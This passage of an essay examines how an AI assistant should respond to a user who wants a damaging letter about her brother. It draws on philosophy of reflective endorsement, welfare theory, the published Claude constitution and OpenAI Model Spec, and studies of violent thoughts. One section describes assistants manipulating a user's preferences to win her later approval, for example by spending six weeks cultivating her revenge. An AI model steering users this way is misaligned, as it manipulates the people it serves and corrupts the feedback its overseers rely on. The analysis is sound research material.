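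Peter Railton adds a second step in *Moral Realism* (1986). He imagines a traveller, Lonnie, who feels wretched and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Railton therefore asks what your informed self would want you to want if that self were about to be in your position. The informed self is an adviser, and what it wants for itself doesn't matter. A woman who knew everything about the estate wouldn't need a solicitor, but she would probably want her ignorant self to see one.

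David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that anyone could be informed in the required way. To compare two lives fairly, you would have to know what each is like from the inside, and secondhand reports convey this poorly. But what some lives are like depends on not having known others. A person who has sampled every modern way of living can no longer experience an Amish life the way someone who has known nothing else does. The woman might have to compare ten years of being reconciled with her brother to ten years of never speaking to him. If she lived through the reconciliation first, she would bring an affection to the estrangement that a permanently estranged sister wouldn't have.

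Connie Rosati raises a related objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). She argues that what people learn changes their character, and that the change depends on who they were before and the order in which they learned it. Suppose the woman first hears about the lonely year her brother spent nursing their mother, and only afterwards that he hid a letter from the solicitor. She may end up sad. If she hears about the letter first, she may dismiss the year of nursing as part of the scheme, even though she ends up knowing the same facts. Rosati also asks why the transformed person's wishes should bind the actual one, who may not recognise herself in that person.

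These objections damage the theory as an account of what is good for someone, but they do less harm to a modest use of it. Nobody needs total information to see that the woman should find out when her mother signed the will. But the more an assistant claims to know about what she "would" want, the more it has to invent, and the order in which it presents the facts may affect the answer.

### Why malice can survive

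None of these accounts guarantees that the reflective self is kinder. Frankfurt calls the unity of a free will "purely structural", meaning that it implies nothing about what the person wants, which could be as trivial as flicking away a crumb. He had already noted in the 1971 essay that second-order volitions need not express a moral view and may even be capricious. The willing avenger has all the inner harmony Frankfurt requires. Brandt's procedure deliberately excludes moral argument, so it is open to the objection Gabriel took from Hume that full information is compatible with any goal.

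Whether learning the facts would soften the user depends on why she wants her brother to suffer. Nussbaum finds two motives in the wish for payback: the hope of undoing the loss and the wish to bring the other person down below oneself. Clear thinking should weaken the first, because her brother's suffering wouldn't undo her loss, but it need not weaken the second, because humiliating him would give her what she wants.

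A defender might say that no decent person would endorse such a thing on reflection. That may be true of most people, but if it is a prediction, it needs evidence, which "Do people later stand by what they wanted in anger?" discusses. If it is a moral requirement, it changes the theory, because the assistant would then judge the user's reflections by its own standard and serve only those it approved of.

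### A formula for reflective endorsement

AI researchers have begun to treat this as a conflict between a user's present and future selves. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) ask whether an AI system should cater to immediate preferences or challenge them when this would benefit the user in the long run. They allow for rational persuasion if the user wants it, and for deliberate obstacles, which they call friction by design, to keep people from losing their own abilities. A day's delay between drafting a letter and sending it would be a mild form of friction, and the woman could ask for it herself.

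Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, put the idea into mathematics. They treat a user's preferences as something that changes during her dealings with an AI system, and they limit how much she may regret the result:

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T), where J_refl(τ) < ε_refl

The symbols have the following meanings:

- T is the moment at which somebody evaluates what happened. Time runs in steps, written t, from 0 to T.
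- θ (theta) is the user's preferences, so θ_T is what she prefers at the moment of evaluation. It has several layers: passing wants, practical goals, her idea of who she is, and her values.
- τ (tau) is the whole course of events. For each step it includes the state of the world (x), her preferences (θ) and her beliefs (b). It also includes what the AI did (a) and how the designers had it present things (m), up to the final step.
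- D_refl is her dissatisfaction with τ, judged from θ_T. It is high if she would then prefer some readily available revision of what happened, and low if she stands by it.
- J_refl is the score that the course of events receives, which in this case is just D_refl.
- ε_refl (epsilon) is the most dissatisfaction that the developers will tolerate.

Suppose the assistant writes a savage letter, the woman sends it at ten past one, and at breakfast she wishes she had waited. She could easily have waited, so D_refl is high and the assistant has broken the limit. If she only wishes that her brother had never touched the house, that doesn't count, because no change to the conversation could have brought it about.

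Whether the letter passes the test depends on the horizon, T. It passes at twenty past one, when she is delighted. It may fail at breakfast and pass again a month later, if the employer has uncovered a fraud by then. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this dependence and mention averaging over a period as an alternative. They also leave open how to measure D_refl and where to set ε_refl. For now, the formula shows precisely which choices are needed, but whoever applies it must make them.

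It also differs from reflective endorsement as philosophers understand it. θ_T does not require the woman to be calm or well informed at time T, and she may be angrier than when she started. Kanwal and Tran partly address this with separate limits. One prohibits the AI from increasing, on average, the factual errors that shape a user's preferences, and another restricts conflict between the layers of her preferences. But a woman who has her facts right and hates her brother on every layer satisfies both limits, and the formula does not include his dissatisfaction.

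### When the assistant has changed the judge

In the same model, the user's next preferences depend partly on what the AI does now. This is a problem for any standard based on later approval, because an assistant can earn that approval either by serving the user well or by changing her into someone who approves.

Most models of decision-making hold fixed the reward function, which specifies how good each outcome is. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues let it change in response to the AI's actions. As Kanwal and Tran summarise the results, each familiar training method favours the user's preferences at a particular moment. Learning from demonstrations favours her earlier preferences, and training on human ratings favours those she has after the interaction. Recommender systems, such as those that choose videos, favour what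 engages her immediately. None of these moments is obviously the right one to favour, and favouring some of them rewards the AI for manipulating her.

Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious rule, under which the AI may do only what is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the user might have. The savage letter fails, because once calm she would prefer that the assistant had done nothing. But the careful complaint to a solicitor's firm may fail too, if under one of those sets of preferences she would rather avoid conflict altogether. Doing nothing always passes, so the rule prevents manipulation largely by preventing the assistant from helping her.

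Later approval isn't enough. Suppose the woman talks to an assistant every night for six weeks. If it agrees each time that her brother is a monster, by the end she calmly and wholeheartedly endorses destroying him. If it instead steers every conversation towards forgiveness, she calmly endorses forgetting the house. Both outcomes satisfy the formula for T at six weeks. The second may look nicer, but if he did cheat her, she has lost her inheritance and no longer objects.

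Even an assistant that never tries to persuade her can distort her later judgment. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mainly when their preferences were weak to begin with. If the assistant helps her send the letter, she may later approve of it partly because she sent it.

Frankfurt would say that the changed woman's wishes are still her own, because he thinks what counts is how a person manages herself now, however she came to be that way. But that doesn't excuse the assistant. In a footnote to the 1971 essay, he imagines that someone deliberately made the willing addict an addict, and he allows that both people may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. In the same way, the woman and the company that spent six weeks cultivating her revenge could both be fully responsible for it.

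In the introduction to *Free Will*, Watson asks whether the conditioned citizens of *Brave New World* might have exactly the second-order volitions that Frankfurt requires. He thinks brainwashing has to be explained differently from compulsive desire, and admits that the same difficulty applies to his own theory. A person can calmly state her values, without deceiving herself, even though someone else instilled them.

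Kanwal and Tran try to restrict the influence directly. They compare the preferences a user is likely to have after using the AI to those she would have had under some baseline, and they cap both the total difference and the change at any single step. The baseline might be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. For the woman, it could be a night's sleep or a talk with a sensible friend. A cap would block both of the six-week campaigns. It would also block an assistant from showing her proof that her mother had chosen to give the house away, because that could change what she wants within a minute.

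The online essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that even plain facts change what people want, so the size of a change can't separate good counsel from manipulation. It considers using the idealised self as the baseline, so that an assistant would be counselling the woman if it moved her towards what she would conclude with unlimited time to reflect, and manipulating her if it moved her away. But if Rosati is right, there is no single conclusion she would reach. The essay's author also sees no way to train the kind of AI it discusses to care about anything so abstract.

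Another proposal in the essay is an AI that doesn't care what the user ends up wanting. The author rejects it because an AI can't explain anything difficult without caring whether people understand, and what people believe affects what they want. That is a serious problem for an AI that must explain unfamiliar ideas to its overseers, but it seems less serious in a quarrel over a house. An assistant can try to make sure the woman understands how to contest a will without trying to influence whether she forgives her brother.

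The approval of a later self shaped by the assistant is therefore evidence in the assistant's favour, but it doesn't settle the matter. The evidence is better if she knows how the assistant influenced her and still approves. Kirk and colleagues want systems to help users recognise patterns in the relationship that they wouldn't endorse if they were aware of them. Her disapproval also deserves more weight than her approval, because if she regrets the letter after six weeks with an assistant that favoured it, she does so despite the assistant's influence.

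Approval given beforehand avoids the difficulty, at least for influence that comes later. Suppose that in March, when she and her brother were on reasonable terms, the woman told the assistant, "If I ever write to you furious about him, make me wait a day." The assistant hadn't yet influenced her feelings about the quarrel, so it can't have produced her consent to the delay. The instruction may still be a mistake, because she might have given it out of the same habit of keeping the peace that stopped her from asking about the will. She should be able to cancel it, though perhaps not at one in the morning while she is furious.

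The willing avenger, who endorses her desire for revenge, could also leave the instruction "Don't let me go soft on him", and it would be just as calm and just as much her own. An assistant that served only the aims she endorses on reflection would then have to remind her about the house whenever she began to forgive him.

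## The case for limits set by other people and by the assistant's role

Suppose the brother did nothing wrong. His mother gave him the house freely, and his sister knows this because she has read the solicitor's file and spoken to the doctor who saw their mother that week. She has slept well, and she has wanted to ruin her brother since they were children. She isn't ashamed of this and expects to still want it next year. She asks an assistant for a letter that will get him sacked.

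An assistant that does what she asks would write the letter. So would one that serves what she endorses on reflection, because she has reflected and knows the facts. Either might hesitate for her sake if she could be taken to court over the letter, but clever wording would reduce that risk. The obvious reason to refuse is that the letter would ruin the life of a man who has done nothing to deserve it, and neither view accounts for that harm.

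### Wishes that don't count

The economist John Harsanyi met the same problem in utilitarianism. He thought the right policy was the one that best satisfied people's preferences on average. He reached this view by asking what someone would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone affected, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. He counted only "true" preferences, meaning those a person would have with the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind. But the calm sister would still be malicious after that correction, and a chooser who might turn out to be her would have to count her pleasure in her brother's ruin.

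Suppose the brother would lose 10 units of satisfaction if he lost his job, and each relative who hates him would gain 1. With one such relative, the total change is −9, so adding up satisfaction gives a reason to let him keep his job. With twelve, the total is +2, which gives a reason to make him lose it, although he has done nothing different.

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi therefore excluded antisocial preferences, including sadism, envy, resentment and malice, from the sum. The total is then −10 no matter how many relatives hate the brother. Harsanyi argued that utilitarians count other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else out of spite. This shows only that nobody owes the sister help. Helping her is wrong because of the brother's loss, which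 still counts after her pleasure is excluded.

Harsanyi excluded only the hostile part of the spiteful person and counted the rest of her in full. An assistant that followed him would give no weight to the sister's wish for her brother's ruin, but would still take care to help with her grief, money and sleep.

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin instead separated personal preferences, about what I get, from external preferences, about what other people get. He imagined a community choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some people who never swim favour the pool because they admire athletes. If the community counts their preferences, Dworkin argued, it counts each swimmer twice, once for his own wish and once for his admirer's. Counting preferences based on contempt has the opposite effect, giving people less because others think less of them.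 By this test, the sister's wish to own the house is personal, and her wish that her brother lose his job is external.

H. L. A. Hart replied that the admirer is a separate person with one vote, so ignoring that vote undercounts him. The test is also too broad for an assistant. If the sister wanted help planning her brother's birthday party, her wish to see him happy would also be external, and disregarding it would be absurd. Dworkin can fairly answer that he was writing about how governments may justify policies that disadvantage someone, whereas an assistant helping one person isn't adding up a population's votes. But that difference also limits how far his argument applies to assistants.

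Dworkin admitted that the two kinds of preference are often tangled. A white student may want white classmates because he enjoys their company. That preference is personal, but he wouldn't have it without his prejudice. The sister may want to be the successful child for once, which is a wish about her own life, but she believes it can come true only if her brother fails.

Robert Goodin's *Laundering Preferences* (1986) defends this kind of cleaning in general terms. Goodin distinguishes filters on what goes into a decision from filters on what comes out of it. An assistant with an input filter would disregard the sister's malice when working out what she needs. With an output filter, it would take the malice into account and then check whether the finished letter violated her brother's rights.

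Goodin's best move is to look for grounds for laundering preferences in the reasons people give for respecting them. People have preferences about their own preferences, and they often drop their meaner wishes when they have to argue in public. Neither fact gives us a reason to discount the calm sister's malice, because she approves of it and would defend it to anyone. But we also respect people's preferences because we respect people, and that reason can't support satisfying a preference for degrading somebody. Unlike the other two arguments, this one applies to the sister even if she has no kinder preferences.

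### Resentful people with good complaints

Resentment is on Harsanyi's list, and most people with a justified complaint are resentful. P. F. Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), described resentment as the ordinary reaction to other people's ill will or indifference towards us. A tenant whose landlord has kept the deposit feels it, and so does a nurse whose manager has suppressed her safety report. An assistant that discounted requests made out of resentment would be least useful to the people with the best reasons to complain. It would also favour calm liars, since a brother who had forged a signature might write about his sister without anger.

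If the filter applied only to unjustified resentment, the assistant would have to know who was right about the house before it could tell which feelings to ignore, and if it knew that, it would hardly need the filter. Motives are also mixed. The woman who wrote at one in the morning may want an investigation and also want her brother to suffer, and the same letter could serve both wishes.

A better question is what the letter would do to the brother and whether that would wrong him. Mill saw that the harm principle needs this distinction between harming someone and wronging him. He wrote in *On Liberty* that whoever wins a competitive examination gains from other people's disappointment, but that the losers have no right to be spared it unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. Joel Feinberg made the point more exactly in *Harm to Others* (1984), where he argued that, for the purposes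 of the harm principle, a harm is a setback to someone's interests that also wrongs him. If a solicitor's firm suspends him after a truthful complaint, he is worse off, but the complaint didn't wrong him because he had no right to keep his misconduct from the firm. If a court awards the sister half the house, the brother loses a great deal, but nobody has wronged him.

English law has long drawn a similar distinction. In *Bradford Corporation v Pickles* (1895), a landowner diverted water that ran under his land towards the city's reservoir, apparently to make the city buy him out. The House of Lords held that a bad motive couldn't make a lawful act unlawful. Motive matters in a claim for malicious prosecution, but the claimant must also show that the prosecutor had no reasonable and probable cause, so a spiteful accuser with good grounds isn't liable. Her spite may still be a fault, and a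 friend might tell her so, but it gives nobody a reason to block her complaint.

A true letter can still be unfair, however. Suppose the brother drank heavily in the winter after their mother died, and his sister was the only person he told. Even an accurate letter telling his employer about it could betray him, since his drinking is none of the employer's business unless it affected his work. A complaint should therefore concern something the recipient has a proper reason to know.

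A truthful letter can also be used as a threat before anyone sends it. Claimants ordinarily write "Settle or I'll sue", but "Sign over half the house or I'll tell your boss" may be blackmail in England, even if everything she would tell the boss is true. An assistant could draft the complaint to the firm and, separately, an offer to settle the claim, but it shouldn't help her demand something in return for her silence.

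The assistant can use this test to decide the calm sister's case without asking about her feelings. She knows that her brother took nothing, so she has no truthful complaint to make about the house. To get him sacked over it, she would have to lie or arrange facts to suggest something false. The assistant can write the letter for the woman who believes that her brother, a solicitor, misled their mother, however much she hates him.

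The brother who sells insurance is still a hard case if he did cheat her. His employer can't return the house. But if he talked a confused old woman into changing her will, and he sells policies to pensioners, his employer has some reason to know. The employer would have much less reason if he drove a delivery van. The test doesn't settle such cases, but it shows which facts the assistant should ask about.

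### What the job requires

The limits so far come from what anyone would owe the brother. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds an argument based on the assistant's role. It argues that when an AI system serves one person in a particular role, developers should align it with the standards appropriate to that role. For a general-purpose assistant, this means the ideal of a good assistant, which differs from both the user's preferences and the whole of human morality.

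The argument includes a different account of training. Suppose a company pays someone to choose the less harmful of two answers. She is applying a standard of harmlessness, not reporting which answer she would enjoy, so her choice is evidence of what that standard requires. The essay concludes that "alignment with human preferences" misdescribes such training, because the preferences are only data from which a model learns to approximate the standard. If that is right, an assistant that declines to write the calm sister's lies is doing the job as people understand it, rather than weighing her preference against a stranger's.

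A professional role can protect outsiders without making the professional neutral. A barrister in England argues for her client against the other side, but she may not draft an allegation of fraud without clear instructions and reasonably credible material to support it. An assistant could follow the same rule. It would work for the sister, not her brother, but it would ask what documents she had before alleging fraud in a letter to his firm.

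The comparison fails in one respect. In a lawsuit, the brother has his own barrister and a judge who must hear him, but an employer who receives a damning letter may fire him without hearing his side. An assistant therefore has reason to be somewhat stricter than a barrister about what it will help someone allege, or at least to suggest sending the complaint to a body that must hear both sides, such as a professional regulator.

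A more general worry is that nobody has settled what an assistant's role is. Barristers have a regulator and rules shaped by centuries of argument. An assistant might resemble a secretary, who types what her employer dictates, or a friend, who might refuse and say why. Whether it should write the letter depends on which of these it resembles, so appealing to "the role" can conceal a choice somebody has already made. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that all relevant stakeholders negotiate the standards. People in the brother's position would then have a say in the rules, though not in the conversation. For now, the companies that build assistants write most of the rules.

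### Anthropic's constitution

In Claude's constitution, which Askell and colleagues published in January 2026, Anthropic explains that it prefers cultivating judgement to imposing rules, because people can apply rules badly in situations nobody foresaw. The constitution has seven absolute prohibitions, on such things as helping to build weapons of mass killing. A letter to an employer is not close to any of them, so Claude has to use its judgement.

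The immediate desires, final goals, autonomy and wellbeing that Claude should balance are all the user's, and the brother's interests are a separate consideration. Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect other people. In a negotiation, they want Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing them. Both descriptions fit the barrister's position fairly well.

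But the sentence about the contractor also includes a more demanding standard. When a user's desires conflict with the wellbeing of third parties, Claude must try to act in the most beneficial way. A contractor can follow every safety code and still build an extension that darkens the neighbour's kitchen. A contractor who had to do whatever was most beneficial might refuse the job. If Claude only had to meet the contractor's standard, it would probably draft a truthful letter about the brother who sells insurance. Under the more demanding standard, it would have to weigh his livelihood against whatever the letter would do for his sister.

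The constitution lists considerations for such comparisons but gives no formula for combining them. Several count against helping with the letter, since losing a job is serious and hard to reverse, and the brother hasn't consented to the risk. Others count in favour, since the sister would be the one to send it and could write it without Claude. Askell and colleagues also hold Claude to a higher standard for what it does unasked than for what a user requests. If she asks for a complaint and Claude volunteers a crueller opening line, Claude is more responsible for that line than if she had requested it.

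They suggest imagining that a thousand different people have sent the same message, since Claude's answer works more like a policy than a single choice. Of a thousand people who say that a brother cheated them and want to write to his employer, some will be right, others mistaken, and a few lying. A draft built around dates and documents serves the first group well and exposes the gaps in the second group's case, perhaps to the senders themselves. It is much less useful to liars than a page of fluent accusations, because they would have to invent the evidence.

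A user's stated purpose can change how Claude should respond. In one example, Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to someone who wants the knife to kill their sister, and it may stay wary even if the person then claims to be joking. "I hope he loses everything" is much weaker evidence of intent to harm. It expresses a hope, and the letter might be justified whatever the user hopes. Claude should decline the calm sister's request, which is closer to the knife example because she has said that her brother is innocent and that she wants to hurt him. Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to help people who have clearly shown an intention to harm others, or to help anyone make defamatory claims about real people.

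They are just as worried about an assistant that refuses too much. They object to unrequested lectures, needless suspicion of users, and watered-down help that Claude passes off as its best. If Claude leaves the word "thief" out of the woman's letter, it should tell her so, though it need not explain why.

The constitution refers to reflective endorsement only on the narrower question of reliance on Claude, where Askell and colleagues accept the forms of reliance a person "would endorse on reflection." This would matter if the woman came back every night to talk about her brother. Claude could keep supporting her while showing that it cared whether she had other people to talk to. She could stop it from suggesting professional help by saying that she only wanted to vent, provided there were no signs of risk. None of this entitles Claude to withhold tonight's letter because she might not want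 it once she is calmer, and Askell and colleagues warn against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI issued the current version of the Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company revised it because models need to understand human intentions and values to handle situations that their instructions don't cover. Its five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that OpenAI now calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant". But the idea of a role remains, because care includes following the relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI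 Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Care also includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, such as the brother.

OpenAI is more explicit than Anthropic about the user's own second thoughts. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post comparing the old and new versions, quotes a passage that comes close to the woman's case: "on reflection a user might regret sending an angry email." GPT may point this out and help the user think it over, but it may not treat its own forecast of what the user will decide as a decision already made. GPT could ask the woman whether she would like to look at the draft again in the morning, and it should accept her answer if she says no.

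This approach avoids the main danger of serving a reflective self, which is that the assistant invents one. But it protects the brother only if his sister has second thoughts, and the calm sister won't. An earlier version of the Spec had the same gap, because OpenAI (2025) told the model to assume that users weakly prefer kindness and the flourishing of humanity unless there was evidence to the contrary. That assumption suits a furious woman at one in the morning, but the calm sister's first message is evidence against it.

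The chain of command, OpenAI's ranking of whose instructions prevail, protects the brother from her. Its top level consists of rules that no user can override. The 2025 version reserved most of these for catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, breaking the law and undermining the chain of command itself, and it barred the model from refusing a request unless the chain of command required it. Mowshowitz reports that the ranking is essentially unchanged, but that the top level now puts more emphasis on rules against exposing private information and breaking the law. The letter about the brother's drinking would probably fall under the privacy rule, and a letter full of deliberate lies under the rule against breaking the law. A truthful, spiteful letter to the insurance company seems to break neither rule. GPT would still have to consider the letter's foreseeable consequences, but it seems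 more likely to warn her and then draft it than to refuse.

The 2025 version also limited what the model may do on its own initiative. If a user was having trouble with a peer, the model could suggest ways to approach him but could never message him itself. OpenAI also barred the model from enforcing law or morality. So, unless asked, the model shouldn't email the brother's employer or warn the brother. "When should a company tell the police?" covers whether the company's staff may step in.

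Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. The angry email example is open to that criticism. Waiting helps both a user who would regret sending the email and the person she is angry with, so GPT never has to choose between them. Developers and users would have learned more from an example about a user who wouldn't regret it. Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI cut back a section on loving humanity while describing the cuts as removing style guidance. Such a section might have given GPT a reason to care about the brother where no rule covers him.

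Both companies concede that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. Even a model that followed them perfectly would have choices to make. If the sister of the brother who sells insurance asked for a truthful letter about him, Claude could draft it and mention a concern, or decline openly because the letter would harm him more than it would help her. GPT has less freedom to decline, but it must still decide how strongly to warn her and how much of her anger to include in the draft.

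## Do violent wishes predict violent acts?

How cautiously Claude or GPT should answer an angry message depends partly on how often people who send such messages become violent. Suppose the woman writes that she keeps picturing her brother dead. If people who say this often attack someone, an assistant should be on guard, even though it will offend many harmless users. If they almost never do, treating her as dangerous will nearly always be a mistake, and she may stop talking to the assistant when she has no one else to talk to at one in the morning.

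Psychologists have studied violent thoughts since at least the early 1990s, mostly in students, teenagers, psychiatric patients and offenders. Their work suggests fairly clearly that such thoughts are common and that most people who have them don't act on them. Threats are a much stronger warning sign of violence. There is very little evidence about people who confide a violent wish to an AI assistant, because nobody in these studies was talking to one.

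### How common the thoughts are

In 1993, Douglas Kenrick and Virgil Sheets asked American undergraduates to describe the last time they had thought about killing someone. They found that 68% had had at least one such fantasy. Across their surveys, the rate was 73% to 79% for men and 58% to 66% for women. The usual triggers were ordinary events such as threats, public humiliations, lovers' quarrels and family arguments. *The association of polyvictimization with violent ideations in late adolescence* (Eisner, Averdijk and colleagues, 2021) puts the rate across student surveys at roughly 50% to 80%.

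The psychologist David Buss surveyed 5,000 people and got even higher figures, 91% of men and 84% of women. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *human nature mating motives may lead to murder book theorizes* (2005), 375 of the 5,000 had committed murder, but that is too few to explain such high figures.

These surveys cover a whole lifetime, so someone who once, at fifteen, imagined pushing a bully under a bus gives the same answer as someone who thinks about killing his wife every night. Surveys about a recent period find lower rates, and they are more useful here because a user's message is about what is on her mind now.

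Eisner and colleagues' Zurich study is the most informative of these. It has followed children who started primary school in the city in 2004. At 17 and 20, the participants completed the team's twelve-item Violent Ideations Scale. They marked how often they had had each thought in the past month, from "never" to "very often." One of the thoughts was "killing a person who humiliated or offended me."

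At 17, 36% had thought about violently getting back at someone who had harmed them, and 13% had thought about killing someone they knew. Fekih-Romdhane, Malaeb and colleagues (2024), in *Psychometric properties of an Arabic translation*, also report from Zurich that 37% had thought about humiliating someone they despised, which is closer to what the woman hopes will happen to her brother. The press release from the University of Cambridge, where Eisner works, gave different numbers for thoughts of killing, about 25% of boys and 13% of girls, which would be about 19% overall. The two counts may differ in how they treat thoughts that someone had only rarely.

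The thoughts become less common with age. At 17, 40% of the participants answered "never" to all twelve items, and by 20, 60% did. Eisner and colleagues later found that the men's scores kept falling up to 24, while the women's levelled off after 20. Adults therefore probably have such thoughts less often than teenagers do. In a community sample of American adults, Thomas Grisso and colleagues (2000) found that 14% had daydreamed or thought about physically hurting someone in the past two months.

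Fekih-Romdhane and colleagues gave the same scale to 577 teenagers in Lebanon, who filled it in online and passed the link to people they knew. 44% had thought at least rarely about using violence to get back at someone, and 29% about killing someone they knew. Only two teenagers thought about killing someone they knew "very often". How often a person has the thought probably matters more than whether she has ever had it. An assistant can't tell much about how often a user has it from a single message, but it might be able to from a few weeks of messages.

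### What people imagine after someone wrongs them

To find out what leads young people to have violent thoughts, Eisner and his colleagues counted how many kinds of mistreatment each participant had suffered in the past year, including bullying, assault, violence from a boyfriend or girlfriend, and aggressive parenting. Participants who had suffered more kinds had more violent thoughts, even after the researchers allowed for how aggressive each participant had been two or three years earlier. Other misfortunes, such as failing an exam or losing a relative, made no detectable difference at 17 and only a small one at 20.

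Using a model, the researchers estimated that a 17-year-old boy who had suffered none of these things had about a 56% chance of having at least one violent thought in a month. For a boy who had suffered ten kinds, the chance was 97%. A survey can't prove that the mistreatment caused the thoughts, but the pattern is a reason for an assistant to ask what happened. If it treats "I want to kill him" only as a sign of danger, it may overlook a teenager whose father beats him.

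A sense of injustice seems to matter too. Goldner, Lev-Wiesel and Simon (2019), in *Revenge Fantasies After Experiencing Traumatic Events*, surveyed 278 Israeli adults, of whom 43% reported sexual abuse and 55% a physical assault. Revenge fantasies averaged 2.2 on a four-point scale, which doesn't show what share of people had them. They were weakly correlated with feeling that life had been unfair (0.21) and almost unrelated to the number of traumatic events a person had been through (0.08). The paper's text and table conflict on whether men or women fantasised more.

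Revenge fantasies are often less violent than the name suggests. Girish and Lev-Wiesel (2025), in *Revenge Fantasies Expressed Through Drawings and Narratives*, asked 152 Indian adults to draw an injustice they had suffered and then what they would like to happen to the person responsible. Some drew direct harm. One woman wanted to throw acid at a man who had threatened to do the same to her. Others left the punishment to God, the police or a judge. Some imagined the person lonely or out of work, and some forgave. One woman wrote, "I don't want them to suffer but I do want them to suffer," and one man drew a table in heaven where he hoped to eat with the people involved.

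The woman hopes her brother loses everything, and her letter would leave the punishment to his employer. Her wish belongs with fantasies of someone being out of work, not with fantasies of attacking someone. Many users who say they want revenge are probably in her position, though nobody has counted them.

### Whether the thoughts lead to violence

People who have more violent thoughts also behave more aggressively. The correlation between the two was 0.60 among 17-year-olds in Zurich, and Fekih-Romdhane and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 in Lebanon. Both are substantial for psychology. But the researchers measured thoughts and behaviour at the same time and relied on self-reports, so a teenager who likes to seem tough would score high on both. The Lebanese aggression measure had only three items, one of them about having threatened people.

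In its developers' test, the Violent Ideations Scale used a cut-off score of 15.5 and identified over 70% of the young people who had already committed robbery, extortion or assault, or carried a weapon. That cut-off appears low. If the scale starts at 12 points, as it does in the later Zurich papers, a person can pass the cut-off by answering "rarely" to four of the twelve items, and the average 17-year-old in Zurich scored about 16. The test also covered only past violence, so it doesn't show whether the scale predicts future violence.

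The Zurich team could directly test whether violent thoughts predict violent acts, since it questioned the same people at 17, 20 and 24. But in its 2021 and 2025 papers, it studied what leads to the thoughts. Aggressive behaviour at 15 predicted more violent thoughts at 17, but aggressive behaviour at 17 did not predict violent thoughts at 20 once the researchers had allowed for thoughts at 17. Neuroscience News' *Young People Who Experience Bullying Are More Likely to Fantasize* quotes Eisner as saying that the 2021 study did not examine whether the thoughts lead to violence.

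He and his colleagues do cite other evidence that violent thoughts can predict violent acts. In studies of the general population, psychiatric inpatients and convicted offenders, people who mentally rehearsed aggression were more likely to behave violently. That is a reason not to dismiss violent thoughts as harmless, but it doesn't show how large the risk is for one person who has them.

Grisso and colleagues asked patients in American psychiatric hospitals whether they ever had daydreams or thoughts about physically hurting others, and how recent, frequent and long-standing these were. About a third of the patients had them, more than twice the rate in the community sample. The researchers then recorded violence in the twenty weeks after the patients went home. The thoughts predicted violence in some groups of patients but not in others. The groups in which they did included patients who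 still reported the thoughts after leaving hospital, which again suggests that persistent thoughts matter more than passing ones.

The most striking result comes from a much smaller study, in which Gary Brucato and colleagues followed 200 young people whose symptoms put them at high risk of psychosis. At the start, 56 of them (28%) described violent thoughts and 12 (6%) had been violent in the past six months. According to Healio's *Screening may prevent violence in individuals at risk for psychosis* (2017), participants with violent thoughts were 13.9 times as likely to commit violence later as those without them, and participants who had recently been violent were 8.3 times as likely as the rest.

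The ratio of 13.9 is high, but only eight of the 200 people were violent during the two years. Even if all eight were among the 56 who had described violent thoughts, the other 48, or 86%, committed no violence that the researchers recorded. With so few cases, one or two people acting differently would have changed the ratio a lot.

The study may understate how dangerous the thoughts were, because the researchers intervened. Columbia Psychiatry's *Screening Those at Risk of Psychosis May Help Prevent Violence* reports that staff treated ten more people whose thoughts had turned into plans and took steps to stop them. If all ten had described violent thoughts at the start and would have attacked someone without this help, at most 18 of the 56 would have been violent, and about two-thirds would not. These were also young people with serious psychiatric symptoms who had told a trained interviewer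 about their thoughts. The share who become violent is probably much lower among all the people who get angry and type something terrible, but nobody has measured it.

### Threats to kill

A person can keep a violent thought to herself, admit it to somebody else, or use it to frighten the person she is angry with. Researchers who study risk need to distinguish these cases, because the people in each group differ in other ways besides how much they reveal.

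*Threats to kill* (Warren, Mullen and colleagues, 2007) followed 613 people convicted of threatening to kill in the Australian state of Victoria in 1993 and 1994. Over the next ten years, 44% were convicted of a violent offence. Nineteen (3%) committed a homicide, and another eight attempted murder. The researchers put the homicide rate at more than 100 times what would be expected by chance.

For most of these people, the threat was a small part of more serious offending, which might explain the violence that followed. So the researchers looked separately at 207 people whose threat was their only or most serious offence and who did not go to prison for it. A third of them later committed a violent offence, and five (2.4%) killed someone. These rates are still very high, and they are likely to be underestimates because many assaults never lead to a conviction.

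Much of this violence was against someone other than the person threatened. The original target was a victim again in 85 cases (13.9%), some of which involved stalking or a further threat but no physical attack. Five of the 613 killed the person they had threatened, about one in 120. The threats seem to have shown that a person was generally dangerous at least as much as they showed what he would do and to whom, so warning the target would not protect most of the later victims.

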